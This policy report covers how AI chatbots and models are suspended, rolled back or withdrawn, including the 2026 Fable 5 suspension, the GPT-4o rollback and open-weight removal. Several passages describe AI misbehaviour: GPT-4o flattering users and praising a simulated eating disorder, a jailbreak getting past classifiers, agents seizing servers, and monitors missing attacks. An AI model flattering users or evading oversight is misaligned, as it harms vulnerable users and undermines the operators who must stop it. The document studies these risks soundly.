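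Goryachev points out that a company running agents on somebody else's model can stop only its own use of that model. If the tutoring firm found that Large was giving children dangerous advice, it could disconnect its own tool but would have to ask Larkspur to protect Large's other users.

Cutting the power to a data centre is a poor way to withdraw a chatbot, because the provider's software may send the requests to copies of the model in another building. Cutting the power makes more sense when operators no longer trust the software to obey them, for example because an agent has taken control of the servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among its controls for data centres. Those limits would make it harder to train a large model, which needs many chips to work closely together, but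 would have little effect on smaller jobs.

Starting with too narrow a measure is usually the least harmful mistake, provided somebody is monitoring the result. If Larkspur locks a criminal's account and the attacks resume from new ones, it can switch off Lark's ability to run computer code, and if that fails, it can still stop Large. But when the model itself is the attacker, working through the milder options first is too slow.

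### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems against attack. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made Fable 5 available to its customers the same day.

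Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported the model to the government. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details.

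Much of the government's case comes from officials and their allies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials also reportedly worried that people in China had gained access without permission (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Britain's AI Security Institute had separately reported progress towards a much broader jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

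Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had revealed only minor software flaws, which weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

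This comparison did not fully answer the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If only the safeguards kept the public from those abilities, a jailbreak mattered even when its first results were unremarkable, because the same method might extract more. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. It also said that the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

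### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence, "until further notice", before providing either model to any foreign country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreign citizens living in the United States, unless they had permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

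In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An American citizen in Ohio could legally have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Geoblocking would not have helped, because an internet address suggests where people are, not their nationality. Business customers were even harder to check, since one company's API account may serve thousands of employees.

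Even a check that correctly identified 99% of foreign persons would have left Anthropic legally exposed. Suppose a million people in the United States use a model, and 50,000 of them count as foreign persons. The check would still let 500 through, and the government could treat each one's access as an illegal export.

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on both a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The rule applies to certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

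Lawyers also questioned whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable 5 to running a finished program without seeing its source code. American rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could argue that foreign companies might copy some of Fable 5's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but the essay argues that this would be a considerable stretch.

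Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, eleven days after Anthropic had complied. The department withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit. A company that doubts that an order is legal may still find it safer to obey first, particularly when the government can also affect its next product.

### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Washington time, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

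This was a model shutdown, and people could still use Claude that evening. Visitors to its website saw a note that Fable 5 was unavailable, according to ChinaTalk, and could use Opus 4.8 or another model instead. AWS customers could also keep using Anthropic's other models.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software to look for every tool that called the model, including tools that switched automatically to the newest one. Such tools could have left a company relying on Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it. The ordinary retirement terms in AWS's *Claude Fable 5* are much less disruptive than a suspension. They rule out retirement before June 2027 and promise at least six months in which the model is labelled as old but still works.

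The models returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small trusted group |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls | None | None |
| 26 June | A second letter allows a partial return | None | More than 100 approved American institutions, once Anthropic reconnects them |
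| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | None yet | The approved institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 | The public | The approved institutions, with wider access still under discussion |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who was using it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the approved institutions included major companies and government agencies. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to change the list at any time.

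Published accounts disagree about the dates. Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* confirms that the controls ended that day, but Anthropic did not reopen the model until 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a freeze of roughly three weeks, which is slightly too long.

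Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, particularly in routine programming, so the restored model was slightly less useful to some programmers.

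Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials did not say which changes led to their decision. Another company in the same position would not have known exactly what to fix, and might have spent two weeks improving its classifier when the government mainly wanted a customer removed.

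### Keeping or deleting the weights

Anthropic still had the weights of both models, so it could reopen Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. Storing the weights costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is expensive because it ties up specialised chips.

Weights are also useful as evidence. If a chatbot encouraged people to harm themselves, investigators with the weights could repeat the conversations and test whether a proposed fix worked. This is one reason for the AI Kill Switch Act to require companies to preserve them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

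There are also good reasons to delete weights. Somebody could steal them and run the model without safeguards. A later manager could put a dangerous model back into service because the company needed the money. A court or regulator may order deletion because the company trained the model on data it had no right to use.

A company can lower the first two risks without destroying the weights by encrypting them, moving them to a machine with no internet connection, and splitting the key between itself and an independent body. Neither could then restart the model alone. This would also slow a legitimate return to service, so it suits a lasting withdrawal better than a two-week suspension.

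Deleting every copy of a model is hard. Cloud companies and the provider's backup systems may have copies. Training usually leaves earlier versions on disk, and the provider may have adapted the model for particular customers. If Larkspur trained Small partly on Large's answers, Small would retain some of Large's abilities after Large was deleted. An inspector can watch Larkspur erase the copies it discloses but cannot prove that there are no others.

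A provider that wants to restore a product exactly must keep its classifiers, its standing instructions and the software that ran it, as well as the model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model but respond differently to dangerous requests because their safeguards differ.

### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out the best-known rollback of a chatbot in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder, the model praised them for going hungry.

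OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It acted twice:

- Late on Sunday night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. This was quick because the weights stayed the same, but it only reduced the problem.
- On Monday 28 April it began replacing the model with the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI moved carefully to avoid causing new faults.

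The update was therefore fully in use for about three days before the rollback began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have encountered the fault even though the company reacted fairly quickly.

OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy earlier. Its automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Part of the cause was a new training signal that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a trial that measures user approval is a poor test for sycophancy.

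OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, according to its own account as quoted by Willison (2025), so it was used to replacing one version with another. It also had a recent version that it knew worked. The rollback restored the earlier model's behaviour, but it could not undo any decision, such as quitting a job, that a user had already made on the bad version's advice.

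A rollback is easiest soon after an update. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so most of its users had recently used an older model that was still running. After a year, customers would have built tools that depended on the newer model's abilities, and the provider might have reassigned the old model's chips.

Returning a chatbot to a version from several years ago is harder than undoing a recent update. An old model knows nothing about events after its training unless it can search for them, and it may not work with today's software. It may also be less safe in some ways, because people have had years to find jailbreaks for it and it lacks the provider's newer safeguards. The provider could add those safeguards, but it would have to test the combination almost as carefully as a new release. OpenAI avoided most of this work in its rollback because it went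 back only one version. Its later retirement of GPT-4o, which drew protests from users, was a model shutdown, not a rollback.

### Common failures and their signs

Many shutdowns and rollbacks go wrong outside the model itself, in the software that decides who can use it and where requests go.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The provider misses a route, such as a cloud company or an old name for the model | Test requests still get answers, or bills still show use of the model |
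| The substitute model has too few machines | Replies slow down and errors rise within minutes of the change |
| The software changes models without telling anyone | The style or quality of answers shifts, while the name on the screen stays the same |
| The block covers too many people or requests | Complaints come from users outside the scope of the order |
| The restored version is not quite the old one | It gives different results on a fixed set of test questions |
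| Account rules are wrong after the return | The model works in tests, but customers cannot select it |
| Nobody has set conditions for return | The incident is over, but the order has no review date |

In the sixth failure, on 17 July, some users could not select Fable 5 for 71 minutes because Anthropic's systems mistakenly required extra payment for it, according to a copy of the status notice in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). To a customer, this would have looked much like another government shutdown. Providers can prevent some confusion by stating on the model selection screen why a model is unavailable.

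Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a chatbot has been shut down. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* sent requests every five minutes to Anthropic's API and to a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A thorough check would also cover the app, the website and each cloud company, from several countries, using both free and paid accounts. But these tests cannot show whether the provider's own staff are still using the model. To find out, a government would need inspectors with access to the company's records, or at least to the logs of the machines that ran the model.

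The most serious failure is noticing the danger too late. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the system missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Human review can also delay the response after a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about its agents, according to Goryachev. That is quick for a person who has to read through an agent's work and decide whether it is an attack or an ordinary programming job, but an agent can send thousands of requests in that time. A company may therefore need to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards, even if most alerts turn out to be false.

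## What stays available after a withdrawal

Even a fully effective shutdown stops only the systems the order covers. People can still switch to a rival chatbot, reach a service in a country where the order does not apply, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware. How many do so depends on how good these alternatives are and how much effort they take to use.

Switching to a rival takes the least trouble, so the effect of a withdrawal depends heavily on how officials word the order. If it names only ChatGPT, people can still get answers from OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Copilot the same day. An order covering every service that answers open-ended requests in conversation would close most of the rivals. But it would also cover Google's AI Mode and perhaps the assistant on a bank's help page, and few supporters of a withdrawal are asking for that.

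### Removing a model whose weights are public

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company behind Lark, published the weights of Small, the weaker of its two models, a year ago. A government now wants nobody to use it. Officials could take these steps:

1. List the files. People adapt open models and publish the results, so Small will have descendants under other names. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Constellation Research. Between 180 and 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026.
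2. Order hosting sites to remove the files. This is more manageable than it sounds, because a small share of models gets nearly all the downloads. theCUBE Research reports that there were 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, and that 1.5% of them (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Sites in other countries may refuse, though.
3. Have Larkspur end the licence. It can stop licensing Small to new users, but its power over existing users depends on the terms. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions.
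4. Order companies to stop renting the model out. Many cloud companies run open models for customers who lack the hardware. These companies have offices and bank accounts, so officials can fine them, at least at home.

None of these steps removes copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said of AI in general, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." A government could make it a crime to keep a copy, but enforcing that would take the kind of policing that Aaronson compared to the war on drugs.

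Adapted versions of open models make this problem worse. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 1,981 American and Chinese open models, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions adapted by other people.

### How many copies exist, and what it takes to run one

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts downloads of leading open language models at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. As with Gemma, repeated downloads inflate the total, but it also misses copies made after a download, since a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

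The companies' own figures need even more care. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded about 154 million Qwen downloads in February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Downloads may have sped up since then, or Alibaba may be counting downloads from other websites and of other kinds of model. Hugging Face's figures for 2026, published in mid-August, were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

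To run a model, anyone with a copy also needs a computer with enough fast memory to hold the weights. Each weight usually takes up two bytes, but developers can compress it to about half a byte if they accept slightly worse answers. The table gives the resulting sizes for four open models. A long conversation needs some extra memory.

| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | What could run the compressed version |
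|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A fairly new laptop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | A server with at least five such chips |

About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the typical private copy probably fits on a laptop and is much weaker than ChatGPT.

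People who want to use a very large open model often rent access to it. DeepSeek, whose best-known models are very large, has far fewer downloads than Qwen. But it had the largest share of open-model tokens, 31%, in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Restricting commercial hosting would therefore probably limit what people can use more than any of the other three steps.

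### How far behind users would fall

Suppose a law banned every closed model, meaning every model whose provider keeps the weights to itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch puts progress at the frontier at about 15 points a year, so people who moved to the best open model would lose roughly:

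15 × 4/12 = 5 points

Epoch AI also measured the gap directly and got 8 points. One likely reason this differs from the simple calculation is that progress comes in jumps. If the best closed model scores 150 in January and its successor scores 158 in May, an open model that reaches 150 in May is four months late but 8 points behind. Epoch found a similar discrepancy in October 2025, when the lag was three months and the gap was about 7 points, although the simple calculation would give less than 4.

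A different index shows the same effect. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Eight points on Epoch's index is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Many people who use a chatbot for letters and recipes would hardly notice it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can also do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

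The real gap may be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. Some of the extra gap may arise because the companies that hosted the open models for the private tests do not always run them as well as the developers do.

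The gap is also wider for people who can't rent a server. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A one-year lag equals 15 points by the simple sum.

The sum leaves out how easy ChatGPT is to use. Anyone can open it on a phone, it has web search and saved conversations, and someone else fixes it when it breaks. Someone with a downloaded model has to install software and may have no web search. Many people would give up then, even if the model was good enough for them.

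It also leaves out the cost of hosting. Suppose, to use an invented price, that a server with eight data-centre chips rents for $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month. That is far too much for one person, but a company that shares the server among 5,000 subscribers needs less than $3 a month from each. A ban on commercial hosting would end this sharing and leave most people with whatever they can run on their own computers.

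Finally, the sum assumes that companies will keep publishing good open models, which they might not do. Epoch's table lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available through an API, although both companies became known for open models. But Rai reported in August that Meta and Nvidia had recently released new open models. If no new open model appeared for two years while companies kept improving closed ones, the gap would grow from 8 points to about 38.

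If a law banned only closed models, a company could keep its chatbot on the market by publishing the weights, which no later order could recall. To avoid encouraging this, the law would also have to cover commercial services built on open models.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

In April 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. It subtracted the change in output in those two countries from the change in Italy, so that anything affecting all three countries, such as a public holiday, would mostly cancel out.

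About 2.4% of programmers who listed an employer or other organisation normally released a finished version of their software on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted, a fall of about 50%. The rate then recovered. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

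A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study that does not report the 50% fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, though Italians resolved fewer reported faults. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days.

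Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by making mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ChatGPT ban and returned to normal afterwards. Output among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced programmers' output did not change significantly.

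The length of the study period cannot fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software takes weeks to write, but they found an 8.7% fall in the first week alone. The two studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both covered only public activity, and much commercial programming is private. The safest conclusion is that the ban had a small effect on programmers, and that nobody has established whether it helped or hurt beginners.

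The evidence of evasion is more consistent. Italian searches for a common type of tool for getting around blocks rose by 52.2 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 20.6 points over the week. Use of one such tool rose by roughly 10%, while use of another barely changed. These figures cover everyone in Italy, not just programmers, and they show increased interest but not how many people succeeded in evading the ban. Evasion also makes the ban's effect on work look smaller than it was, because the studies count people who evaded it as having lost ChatGPT.

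There is less evidence that Italians switched to other products. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether programmers had moved to GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the programmers probably had not switched to Copilot.

Studies of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban disagree about whether Italians had another chatbot to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe, and the launch dates support them. Italians now have many more rivals to choose from, so a ban on ChatGPT alone would probably lead to much more switching than the 2023 ban did.

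### Countries without American chatbots

A block that lasts for years gives local companies time to build substitutes. ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries when Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024. China has gone furthest in replacing it, and some Chinese models are now close to the best American ones. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

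Chinese models have also spread well beyond China. Lambert and Brand found that downloads of Chinese open models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion in the year to March 2026, while downloads of American ones reached 723 million. Hugging Face (2026) reported that most of the trending new models of 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) surveyed research papers and found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in those that relied on a single family of models. Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to Rai.

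China's huge home market and many skilled engineers contributed to this growth, along with the absence of ChatGPT. A smaller country that withdrew American chatbots would be more likely to use Chinese ones than to build its own. Rai also wrote that export controls, including the brief restriction on Fable 5, did not appear to be slowing Chinese companies, but the Fable 5 restriction was too short to be strong evidence.

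Users who switch to a foreign service can also end up with less protection. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to satisfy Italy's data-protection authority, but the companies behind DeepSeek did not accept that European law applied to them. A European ban on ChatGPT that moved people to DeepSeek would leave their privacy less protected.

An American withdrawal would face a similar problem with open models. The government could order Google to stop distributing Gemma, but it could not order Alibaba to stop publishing Qwen. It could still tell American hosting sites and cloud companies to drop Qwen, which would make it much less convenient for Americans to use.

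### What partial success would mean

A withdrawal can greatly reduce the use of chatbots even if some remain available. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people in a country each send a chatbot 20 requests a week. After a withdrawal, half of them stop using chatbots. The other half switch to a rival, a foreign service or an open model, but these are less convenient, so they send only 10 requests a week each. The weekly total falls by 75%, from 200 million requests to 50 million, although 5 million people still use chatbots. Officials could get this result by acting only against companies, as the TikTok law did, and not against individual users.

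Whether a 75% fall is enough depends on the harm. It could do almost nothing against skilled criminals, who are among the people most likely to keep using AI. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Withdrawing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not stop somebody from repeating this with a private copy of the model.

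Partial success would be more useful against dependence and social pressure. People who use a chatbot mainly because it is on their phone are the most likely to stop when it disappears. When they stop, others find it easier to stop too, as the experiment with parents by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues suggests. If the number of users in a class of 30 fell from 24 to 6, those six might keep some advantage in their homework, but the other children's parents would feel much less pressure to buy them a chatbot.

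## What users and organisations lose, and how a phase-out could be managed

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to estimate the monetary value of what people lose when they stop using chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up every AI tool, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for money.

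### The price of a month without AI

Each person saw a single offer, which the researchers picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. More people accept as the offer rises, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln p))

The survey answers determine a and b. Half of users accept when p equals e^(−a/b), which came to about $11. The average price is the area under the opposite curve, the share who refuse, between $0 and $500. That came to $124.50. The total for the country is then a multiplication:

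$124.50 a month × 12 months × 115.3 million users = about $172 billion a year

The same method put the consumer surplus from AI at $116 billion in July 2025. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated it at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four large providers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from new users.

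The average is 11 times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half would give it up for the price of a sandwich and a coffee, while 12% refused even $500. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high asking price, followed by use at work. Most users would therefore lose little in a withdrawal, but some would lose a great deal, which matters when deciding who needs the most help.

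The total could easily be too low. The calculation assumes nobody would need more than $500. If the 12% who refused that offer needed $1,000 on average (an invented figure), the overall average would rise by 0.12 × $500, or $60, and the total by about $83 billion. The user count also leaves out everyone under 18 or over 64. And a year without AI might be more than 12 times as bad as a month, because people can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year.

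The survey estimate could also be too high. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often name different prices when no real money is involved. The question also asks people to go without AI while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that TikTok users wanted $55 to quit on their own but would pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit together. Some of the value people place on AI at school or work may likewise come from not wanting to go without it while others use it.

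Dependence can also raise the price people ask to give up AI. A programmer who has stopped practising may demand more money to go without it than she did as a beginner, and that increase would appear in the survey as a gain. The Turkish students whose maths scores fell after they lost their chatbot might also have asked a high price to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list addiction and lost expertise among the effects they did not measure.

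The $172 billion is the value of all AI tools together. Users would lose much less if only ChatGPT closed, because the people in the survey used 2.6 products on average. Those who used several did not value AI significantly more than those who used one, which suggests that many users could replace one chatbot with another.

### Share prices during the Italian ban

Italy went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, so researchers could study a real withdrawal instead of asking people in surveys to imagine one. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined whether it affected programmers' work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, examined whether it affected share prices. They paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profits in the same industries elsewhere in the EU or in Britain. They classed firms in information and in professional,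 scientific and technical services as highly exposed because ChatGPT can help with many of their tasks.

During the ban, exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value relative to the comparison. This figure needs some care, because it combines two differences:

- In Italy, exposed firms did about 4 percentage points worse than other firms.
- In the rest of the sample, exposed firms did 4.7 points better than other firms.

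The gap between the two is 8.7 points, and more than half of it comes from gains outside Italy. The result depends on assuming that, without the ban, exposed Italian firms would have gained as much as exposed firms elsewhere. Other measures of exposure gave similar results. The researchers also found no such pattern when a ratings agency lowered its outlook on Italy's debt in August 2022, which makes it less likely that a general problem in Italy explains the gap.

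The Italian stock market did not move significantly. Young and small firms did about 7% worse than older and larger ones, so the ban may have protected some established companies from competitors that were using ChatGPT to catch up. One firm's loss can be another's gain, so the 9% figure does not measure Italy's overall loss.

Exposed firms' shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The researchers suggest that investors had become worried about future regulation. That is possible, but the shares could also have stayed down because something other than the ban caused part of the nine per cent fall, which is large for a four-week interruption to a product that was only four months old.

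In Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, Bertomeu drew on the results to criticise the regulator for acting without a cost-benefit analysis or public consultation. But share prices reflect only part of the costs, and they do not measure the benefit to people whose data OpenAI was using.

The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no longer mentions the fall in share prices and concentrates on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts did, and forecasts became less accurate. This is better evidence of lost work than the fall in share prices, because both groups covered the same firms.

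### What happens during an outage

ChatGPT sometimes goes down for a few hours, which lets researchers study what happens when users briefly lose access. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used these outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). That makes sense if investors were using ChatGPT to read the news.

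Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, which examined trading in five-minute periods, found that small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a test on placebo outages showed no effect.

These studies show that people were using ChatGPT for serious work within months of its release, but they are a poor guide to the effects of a lasting withdrawal. An investor whose chatbot fails for two hours may trade later that day, and users have little reason to switch suppliers over such a short fault. After a permanent closure, people would have time to adapt, but the work they had postponed would also pile up.

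Some of the private gains would also disappear without much loss to society. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds that did not, while other investment companies saw no significant gain. If a fund earns more by trading faster than its rivals, much of its gain comes at their expense. But Cheng and colleagues also found that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run, and a withdrawal would end that benefit.

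### How many people wanted GPT-4o back

Some users become attached to a particular model, and money is a poor measure of what they lose when it is removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts the same day, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025).

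Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow".

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so even this small share could be as many as 900,000 people, though probably fewer, because not everyone uses ChatGPT daily.

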